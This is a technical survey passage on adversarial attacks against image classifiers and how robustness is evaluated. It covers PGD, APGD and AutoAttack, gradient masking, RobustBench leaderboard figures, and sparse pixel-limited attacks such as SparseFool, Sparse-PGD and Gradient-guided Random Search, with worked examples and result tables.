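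Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a standard network of the time. FGSM halved the accuracy at ε = 2, but raising ε further had little effect until ε = 32. A later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), reports error rates of 63 to 69 per cent over that range. The iterative method caused more misclassifications than FGSM at every ε below about 48. Above that, it stopped improving, while FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero at ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the images.

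A targeted version, which stepped towards the class the network had assigned the lowest probability, caused the network to misclassify most images even at fairly small perturbation budgets. The network still misclassified many of the altered images after Kurakin and colleagues printed them and photographed the prints with a phone.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the iterative method as a case of projected gradient descent, or PGD, a general technique for optimizing under constraints:

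xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

The projection Π replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest allowed one. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the same as clipping each coordinate, so the update is not new. But PGD starts at a random point within the budget, so the attacker can run the search several times and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm exceeds ε, projection scales it back to ε. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards can shorten the perturbation but not lengthen it. An ℓ1 budget requires a different step and projection.

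A three-pixel example shows the procedure. Suppose the margin is

m = 2.9 − 3x₁ − x₂ + 5.5x₃ − 10x₁x₃,

the original image is (0.50, 0.95, 0.20), the budget is ε = 0.10 and the step size is 0.08. The attacker wants to lower m, and the direction that does so is (3 + 10x₃, 1, 10x₁ − 5.5). Pixel 1 must stay between 0.40 and 0.60, pixel 2 between 0.85 and 1.00 (white), and pixel 3 between 0.10 and 0.30.

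| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Random start | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| First step, signs (+, +, −) | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.18 | |
| After projection | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Second step, signs (+, +, +) | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.26 | |
| After projection | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.03 |

The second iteration makes the margin negative, so the attack succeeds. FGSM fails on the same image. At the original point, the sign for pixel 3 is negative, so FGSM moves the image to (0.60, 1.00, 0.10), where the margin is still 0.05. Once pixel 1 has passed 0.55, brightening pixel 3 lowers the margin, but an attack can detect this only by recomputing the gradient.

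Mądry and colleagues also tested how much the random start matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. They could not rule out rare points with a much higher loss that PGD might never reach.

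### Adversarial training

Fast attacks were first used to improve the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a loss that gave equal weight to the original images and to FGSM examples recomputed as the weights changed. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, whereas training on random noise of the same amplitude left the error rate at 86 per cent or higher. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81 per cent.

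Resistance to FGSM turned out to be a weak test. At large budgets, Mądry and colleagues found, a network trained on FGSM examples learns to handle that narrow set of images and has no resistance to PGD. They therefore trained on PGD examples instead, treating training as a problem with two levels:

minimise over the weights the average of max L(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ within the budget.

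PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights using the images PGD produces. The table lists these results beside the earlier ones.

| Year | Data and training | Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MNIST, ordinary | FGSM | 0.25 | about 99% | 10.6% |
| 2014 | MNIST, on FGSM examples | FGSM | 0.25 | about 99% | 82.1% |
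| 2017 | MNIST, ordinary | FGSM | 0.3 | 99.2% | 6.4% |
| 2017 | MNIST, on PGD examples | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 0.3 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| 2017 | CIFAR-10, on PGD examples | FGSM | 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% |
| 2017 | CIFAR-10, on PGD examples | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The last two rows concern the same network, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by 10 points. Training against PGD also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2 per cent for the CIFAR-10 architecture with ordinary training. Small networks fared worse, and some that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

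### APGD and the step size

PGD still leaves the attacker to choose α. Steps that are too long overshoot, and steps that are too short stall at a mediocre point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated the choice. Their Auto-PGD, or APGD, first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in a quarter of the previous movement:

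z = Π(xᵗ + η·s),
xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + 0.75(z − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹)).

Here s is the sign of the gradient for an ℓ∞ budget and the normalised gradient for an ℓ2 budget. The step size η starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted region in one step. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks whether to halve η after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if η was not halved at the previous check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The number of iterations is the only setting left to the user.

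Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using the same number of iterations for each attack. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD found more errors than the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.8 per cent under the best single PGD setting and 54.0 per cent under APGD. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin lowered robust accuracy under APGD to 49.5 per cent, a much larger change than the new step rule had made.

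### Cross-entropy or margin

Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. Multiplying the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the first section by 200 leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the runner-up's probability to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then zero in every coordinate, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

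This happened with a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Their network classified 81.3 per cent of the original images correctly, and APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.7 per cent. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, the zeros largely disappeared from the gradient and ordinary PGD found far more errors.

The margin avoids most of this trouble, since its gradient does not fade with confidence, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score. This is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

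DLR = −(margin) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the scores above, the DLR loss is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53, and multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it. The loss needs at least three classes. Over the 43 networks, APGD averaged 48.5 per cent with the DLR loss, about a point below its average with the plain margin loss. On single networks, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss hardly mattered for ℓ2 budgets. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD gave 45.8 per cent with cross-entropy and 46.8 per cent with a margin loss.

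### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Gradient masking can occur when a network is so confident that its gradient vanishes, when an operation such as rounding has no useful derivative, or when randomness inside the network makes each gradient a noisy sample. Attackers can counter the first by changing the loss, the second by using a smooth substitute for the operation in the backward pass (a technique called BPDA), and the third by averaging the gradient over many random runs.

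Gradient masking is easiest to recognise when a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, despite having less information about the network. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks trained on FGSM examples that resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. The white-box attacks must therefore have missed some inputs that the networks misclassify. One remedy was to perturb the image randomly before the FGSM step.

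To catch such failures without tuning an attack for each defence, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

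AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts as successful on an image if any of them fools the classifier. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic networks from published defences and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from a PGD run with 180 restarts that required much more computation.

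The table shows five CIFAR-10 defences, named after the researchers who proposed them. All figures are percentages, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
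| Zhang and Xu | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

For the first defence, a variant of adversarial training, the attacks give nearly the same result, and the claimed robust accuracy was only 3 points too high. For the last, an attack using only the cross-entropy loss would have made a network with no robustness look almost perfectly robust. The defence by Xiao and colleagues shows why the set should include an attack that doesn't use gradients. FAB found no errors on it, and random search outperformed both versions of APGD.

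Networks with random components did no better. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than published for all nine that Croce and Hein checked, with drops of more than 10 percentage points for seven of them. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues fell only slightly, to 44.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 88.5 per cent on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD therefore roughly held for their own networks, but PGD with cross-entropy was not a reliable test of other people's networks.

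### Current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a preprint covering 186 of the leaderboard's models, lists the following as the highest accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
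| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% |

The first figure, 75.28 per cent, is too high. All three networks use MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal features. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. For the first network this is 73.10 per cent, reached by APGD with a smooth substitute for the MeanSparse operation. The same network without MeanSparse has an accuracy of 73.71 per cent and was ranked first as of April 2026. MeanSparse's apparent gain on this network therefore came from a failure of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent, again to just below the network without MeanSparse. The other two figures in the table may be inflated in the same way.

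*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit such tailored attacks because a defence can adapt to AutoAttack, as to any fixed test. The leading CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. The preprint *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. The preprint omits FAB from its tests as too weak to threaten the models it covers.

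The RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet probably lags behind published results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous records under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for ℓ∞ and 14.2 for ℓ2, using a very large network and web-scale training data. The best ℓ∞ robust accuracy on RobustBench at about that time was just under 60 per cent. If that was the earlier record, the new one is around 71 per cent. RobustBench has no ℓ2 track for ImageNet, and the 2020 AutoAttack tests provide only an old reference point, 28.3 per cent at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

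Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compares them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and finds that they lose an average of 7.6 points of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, 3.5 on the ℓ2 track and 8.5 on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody has published results for an ordinary network with the same one.

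### What one budget can show

For a deterministic network, robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper bound on the true value, apart from sampling error, and a weak attack can make the measured value too high. The bound also applies at larger budgets in the same norm. If an attack leaves 45 per cent of images correct at 8/255, true robust accuracy cannot exceed 45 per cent at that budget or any larger one.

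As the attack budget grows, accuracy falls faster for some classifiers than for others. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 kept most of its accuracy up to that budget and lost it sharply just beyond. JEM-10, a randomised defence tested by Croce and Hein, kept 48 per cent accuracy at 4/255 but only 10 per cent at 8/255. Accuracy stops being informative about the classifier when the budget is large enough. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the images apart.

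Scionis and colleagues add that rankings of defences can change with the budget, and that AutoAttack does not estimate how many errors it has missed. Its settings are fixed, so users cannot get a tighter estimate by running it for longer, although it already used up to 7,566 forward and backward passes in their tests. An ℓ∞ figure also does not measure how well the same network would resist an attacker who changed only a few pixels, each by as much as the pixel range allows.

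## Experiments with sparse attacks on images

PGD suits ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets because the attacker can build up a good perturbation in small steps. The attacker cannot do this when the limit is k changed pixels, each free to take any colour. Researchers have spent a decade adapting gradient attacks to this limit, but on some networks a random search that uses no gradients outperformed most of these attacks.

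### Why a pixel limit is hard for gradient methods

The set of allowed perturbations is not convex, so a straight line between two allowed perturbations can leave the set. With a budget of one pixel, the perturbations (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), changes two pixels. The attacker therefore cannot shift the change gradually from one pixel to another. Under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, the midpoint of two allowed perturbations is always allowed.

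Choosing the pixels is also a combinatorial problem. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, before any choice of colour. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, point out that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to find it. The number of changed pixels gives no useful gradient, because it rises by one when a pixel first changes and then stays constant however much more that pixel changes.

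Testing every pixel separately is possible but slow. CornerSearch, a black-box attack by Croce and Hein, tries eight extreme colours at each pixel, in which every channel is 0 or 1. That takes 8,192 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 × 224 image. The attack then combines single-pixel changes at random, favouring those that had the largest effect individually. Zhong and Liu needed about ten hours to run it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and put the time for larger images at nearly a week per run.

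### Ranking pixels by their gradients

The 2016 Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) replaces most of these tests with gradients. It computes the gradient of every class score with respect to the input and gives each pair of coordinates a saliency score, which is high if changing the pair would raise the target class's score and lower the others. It changes the highest-scoring pair, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the network predicts the target class.

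Modas and colleagues ran JSMA on CIFAR-10 with a random target class but counted any change of label as a success. It fooled a VGG-19 network on 98 per cent of images, changing a median of 2.25 per cent of the pixels, or about 23. On a ResNet-18 it succeeded every time but needed to change about 40 pixels. JSMA is practical only for small images because it searches over pairs of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million such pairs and a 224 × 224 image has over 11 billion, so they left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests.

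Sparse attacks are stronger when they recompute the gradients during the attack. GreedyPixel, an attack from 2025, ranks the pixels only once, using the gradient at the original image. The preprint *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested it on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels. GreedyPixel left robust accuracy at 48 to 69 per cent, while the strongest attack on each network reduced it to 12 per cent or less.

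Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* starts with a dense ℓ2 perturbation that already fools the network and prunes it. For each coordinate, it multiplies the gradient by the change made there, which gives a first-order estimate of how much that change contributes. It restores the coordinate with the smallest contribution to its original value, fixes it there, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining coordinates. It repeats this until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last successful perturbation. The attack cannot undo an early mistake in choosing which coordinates to restore, and each round of pruning requires another optimization.

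### Treating the decision boundary as flat

SparseFool avoids both the pairs and the repeated pruning by solving a linear problem. It first runs DeepFool, a fast ℓ2 attack, to find a point just across the decision boundary. The difference between the two classes' gradients at that point gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and SparseFool treats the boundary as flat there. It then moves the coordinate with the largest entry in that direction until the image reaches the flat boundary or the coordinate reaches the end of the pixel range. If the coordinate reaches its limit first, SparseFool moves the coordinate with the next-largest entry. If the network still gives the original label after the image reaches the flat boundary, SparseFool repeats the procedure from the new image.

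This is the greedy rule for a capped ℓ1 budget, and Modas and colleagues showed how much the cap matters. They first ran a version of DeepFool that minimised the ℓ1 size but ignored the pixel range. It fooled a VGG-16 network on almost all ImageNet images while changing only 0.037 per cent of the pixels. When they clipped the results to valid colours, the success rate fell to 13 per cent. Clipping during the attack's iterations did not help either. Clipping has little effect on a dense attack because few pixels leave the range, and those that do exceed it only slightly.

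SparseFool fooled four standard ImageNet networks on all 4,000 test images. On VGG-16 it changed a median of 0.18 per cent of the pixels, or about 90 in a 224 × 224 image, and took 5 seconds per image. Modas and colleagues then set the same number of randomly chosen coordinates to extreme values, but this fooled the networks only 10 to 18 per cent of the time. The choice of pixels therefore accounts for most of SparseFool's success.

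SparseFool's perturbations were still far from the smallest possible. On CIFAR-10 it changed a median of 11 to 13 pixels, while an evolutionary search called the one-pixel attack needed only about two. However, the one-pixel attack was hundreds of times slower, and Modas and colleagues tested it on only 100 images. On MNIST, SparseFool changed fewer pixels than the one-pixel attack, 1.66 per cent compared with 9.43 per cent.

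### Projecting onto k pixels

Croce and Hein adapted PGD directly in their attack PGD₀. It takes a dense gradient step, clips every pixel to the valid range, keeps the k pixels with the largest gain, and restores the others to their original values. A pixel's gain is the squared distance it moved in the step minus the squared distance clipping moved it back.

Suppose a step moves a grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.3 and clipping returns it to 1.0. Its gain is 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07. If the step moves another pixel from 0.5 to 0.8, that pixel's gain is 0.3² = 0.09. The second pixel ranks higher, although the step moved it less, because more of its movement stays within the valid range. Sorting the gains gives the exact nearest permitted image, so the projection takes little computation even though the permitted set is not convex.

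The projection is exact, but the search that uses it often stops at a poor set of pixels. When the projection restores a pixel to its original value, the pixel loses its accumulated change and can return only by displacing one of the current k pixels in a single step. Zhong and Liu report that PGD₀ is very likely to get stuck in local maxima. When allowed to change 20 pixels, PGD₀ lowered the robust accuracy of four ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks to between 21 and 29 per cent, whereas the best combination of attacks lowered it to between 5 and 7 per cent.

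### Replacing the count with a smooth function

Cinà and colleagues made the count differentiable. Their minimum-norm attack, σ-zero, replaces ‖δ‖₀ with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged coordinate contributes 0 to this sum, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996. The attack minimises a loss plus this sum divided by the number of coordinates. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the network classifies the image correctly, and drops to zero once the network misclassifies it, leaving only the sum term to minimise. Cinà and colleagues rescale every gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which means the small sum term can produce full-sized steps on its own.

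In an ablation, the smooth count alone led the attack to change every coordinate by a small amount. After each step, σ-zero therefore sets to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises slightly after each step that leaves the image misclassified and falls slightly otherwise. The attack thus removes changes until the network classifies the image correctly again, then allows some back, and records the sparsest set of changes that caused a misclassification. The steps and the threshold adjustments both shrink over the run.

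In 1,000 steps, σ-zero fooled the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network of Carmon and colleagues by altering a median of 11 of the 3,072 channel values. The best rival minimum-norm attack needed 16, took about six times as long, and had to start from an image that the network already misclassified. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero's median was 5 values, but this understates the changes needed because it includes images that the network misclassified from the start.

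Cinà and colleagues also stopped σ-zero at fixed budgets to compare it with PGD₀, Sparse-PGD and random search. It had the highest or joint-highest success rate in 22 of the 26 comparisons in their main results. The 2026 preprint, which measures the budget in pixels, reports a different ranking. With 20 pixels, σ-zero left the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracy of 19 to 37 per cent, two to six times the accuracy left by the strongest ensemble. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, it came close to the ensemble on four of five networks and slightly beat it on one.

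The counting rule probably explains part of this reversal, because σ-zero counts channel values and so makes little use of the extra freedom the pixel rule allows. It is also a minimum-norm attack, so it does not optimize for success within a set budget.

### A learned mask, and a random search without gradients

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, chooses which pixels to change separately from their new colours. The perturbation is δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a proposed change for every pixel and m is a mask that is 1 at the k selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. The attack updates p with sign steps, as in ℓ∞ PGD, limited only by the pixel range. To learn the mask, it gives each pixel a continuous score, updates the scores using the gradient, and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

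The mask changes only when the order of the scores changes. If four pixels have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 and k is 2, raising the third score to 0.8 has no effect on the image, while raising it to 1.0 replaces the second pixel with the third. Sparse-PGD therefore draws new random scores whenever the mask has stayed the same for three steps. It has a projected version, which updates the proposed changes only for selected pixels, and an unprojected version, which updates them for all pixels so that a newly selected pixel already has a useful colour. Neither version was stronger on every network.

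Sparse-RS, an earlier black-box attack, starts by changing k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them, changes the same number of other pixels to random extreme colours, and keeps the new image only if the loss has improved. It swaps fewer pixels as the search continues.

Zhong and Liu combined both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS into sparse-AutoAttack, running each attack for 10,000 steps. Once one attack succeeds on an image, the later attacks skip it. The table gives the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent, when an attack may change 20 pixels. For each network, it shows the better of the two Sparse-PGD results. The last two networks were adversarially trained with Sparse-PGD. sTRADES is a variant of this training that weighs accuracy on the original images separately.

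| Network trained on | Clean | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 92.4 | 26.9 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 95.2 | 31.8 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| PGD₀ | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

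The network trained on PGD₀ was robust to little other than PGD₀. Its robust accuracy fell from 56 per cent under that attack to 2.4 per cent under the ensemble. The two networks trained on Sparse-PGD also appeared much more robust under Sparse-PGD than they were, but more than a third of the images for one network and more than 60 per cent for the other remained correctly classified under every attack in the table.

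Sparse-PGD's advantage is speed. With fewer than about 1,000 steps, it beat Sparse-RS by a wide margin on most networks, so Zhong and Liu could train with 20 steps per image. Training with 20 steps of Sparse-RS gave poor results.

### Rows, patches and letters

Dirt or a sticker covers neighbouring pixels. For such cases, Zhong and Liu limit how many groups of pixels an attack may change. A group can be a row, a square patch or any other fixed pattern. The mask then selects positions instead of individual pixels, and the attack places the pattern at each selected position. Where two patterns overlap, the shared pixels count as changed.

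A single 5 × 5 patch lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 1.7 per cent. The sTRADES network kept 61.7 per cent accuracy against 20 scattered pixels, but only 26.7 per cent against the 25 pixels of the patch. Training on patches of that size instead raised accuracy against the patch to 55.9 per cent.

Sparse-PGD was also the stronger attack with patches. On the sTRADES network, it reduced accuracy to 26.7 per cent, while a version of Sparse-RS for patches left it at 56.4 per cent. With scattered pixels, Sparse-RS was the stronger attack on the same network. Whether the network's gradients help an attacker therefore depends on which changes the budget allows.

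Attacks that change a pattern of pixels can also cap the change to each pixel. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a faint letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255 per channel, reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.0 per cent. With the same cap, a 208-pixel circle reduced accuracy to 44.2 per cent, and the cap had to be eight times as large to reduce it to 8.8 per cent.

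### How far a gradient can predict a whole-pixel change

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains why attacks such as Sparse-PGD fail on some networks and proposes a replacement, Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS. The explanation starts with the error of the first-order prediction. Let v be the change to one pixel with C channels, g the gradient of the margin at that pixel, and λ a bound on how fast this gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. After the pixel has moved a fraction t of the way, its gradient can have changed by at most λt‖v‖₂. Adding up this discrepancy over the whole path gives

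|true change in margin − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖₂²/2 ≤ λC/2.

The last step holds because no channel can change by more than 1. For a colour image, the predicted fall must therefore exceed 1.5λ for the bound to guarantee that a new pixel lowers the margin. If no channel could change by more than 8/255, the bound on the error would be about 1,000 times smaller, but the largest predicted fall would be only 32 times smaller. The gradient is therefore far less reliable for predicting the effect of fully changing a single pixel's colour than for predicting the effect of the small change a dense attack makes to it.

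Nobody knows λ for these networks, and ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, so the preprint measured the error directly. It stopped a search before its 1,000th step, changed one further pixel at a time to the extreme colour selected using the gradient, and compared the predicted change in the margin with the true one. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. It was negative on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network (−0.09) and on the two trained on Sparse-PGD (−0.29 for sAT and −0.13 for sTRADES). These figures are for images on which the search had not yet fooled the network, so the gradient may be more reliable on easier ones.

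The highest-ranked pixels could be the worst ones to change. On one robust ImageNet ResNet-18, changing the top 0.1 per cent of pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but raised it by 0.020.

The gradient was more reliable for other purposes. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the extreme colour it indicated was the best of the eight in 26 to 36 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. It was also better at identifying which altered pixels to restore. The effect of restoring a pixel is estimated by multiplying the gradient by the existing change, the quantity Carlini and Wagner used for pruning. On the four robust ImageNet networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effect, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for the ranking of new pixels. On the robust CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate's correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.44, so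 pruning by this rule would be much riskier there.

### Proposing with the gradient and accepting by the true loss

GRS starts like Sparse-RS, with k random pixels, and improves them by swaps. Each step costs one forward and one backward pass:

- Draw new pixels at random, with a mild preference for those whose predicted effect is large. A pixel one standard deviation above the average is 1.28 times as likely to be drawn as an average one.
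- Draw equally many altered pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least. Here one standard deviation makes a pixel 2.7 times as likely.
- Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient indicate.
- Run the network on the new image and keep the swap only if the true margin has fallen.
- After a rejected swap, do not propose the same pixels again until a swap succeeds or too few untried pixels are left.

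The number of pixels per swap starts at 80 per cent of k and falls to one.

Accepting a new image only when it improves the true margin matters most. Sparse-PGD moves to every new image, even a worse one, so misleading gradients can undo its progress. In a simple model from the preprint, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack succeeds once its 20 pixels include 10 of them. If the gradient contains no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that tries random swaps and keeps only those that help needs about 300 steps on average, because each accepted swap preserves the earlier gains.

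In the model, every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount. Real pixels differ in their effects, but these effects were nearly additive. The summed effects of adding one pixel and restoring another had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of swapping them. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy was 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points higher on five CIFAR-10 configurations and 9.1 to 24.0 points higher on five ImageNet networks. No other change to the attack had nearly as large an effect.

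Zhong and Liu attribute the large amount of gradient masking in sparse attacks to the non-convex budget, because projection often moves the perturbation far from the direction of the gradient. But both versions of GRS used the same budget, and on the sTRADES network robust accuracy was 58.0 per cent when GRS accepted only improvements and 87.2 per cent when it accepted everything. The acceptance rule therefore explains much of the failure, although the negative correlations show that the gradients of these networks are also misleading.

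### GRS against the ensemble

The main comparison covers 18 settings: 13 CIFAR-10 configurations with 5, 10 or 20 pixels, and 5 ImageNet networks with 50 pixels. In 17 of the 18, GRS was at least as strong as the best single member of sparse-AutoAttack and at most one point weaker than the whole ensemble. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble in 8 settings, level with it in 9, and significantly weaker in 1. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of these settings, again with the better Sparse-PGD result.

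| Network | Pixels | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained WideResNet | 20 | 18.8 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
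| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 | 50 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained XCiT transformer | 50 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

The gains over the ensemble are modest, at most 3.3 points, but GRS needs less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of GRS equal 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, and the three members of the ensemble took 527 to 699. These timings come from running every member on every image. The ensemble normally skips images on which an earlier member has succeeded, so GRS saves less time in practice. An earlier version of GRS, given nearly the ensemble's full budget, was significantly stronger on 8 of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and weaker on 1.

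Tuning may have helped a little. Three of the preprint's settings came from comparing nine variants on two of the ImageNet networks. On new images, these choices lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 and 2.8 points on those two networks, but only by 0.9 to 1.6 on the other three. There is also no explanation yet for why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the sTRADES network, where every measurement of single changes suggested that the gradient should not help.

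### Weak search or robust network?

Poor search methods have made sparse attacks look weaker than they are. When Zhong and Liu tested three attacks on the same ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, each with a budget of 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 52.6 per cent under SparseFool, 25.2 per cent under PGD₀ and 5.3 per cent under sparse-AutoAttack.

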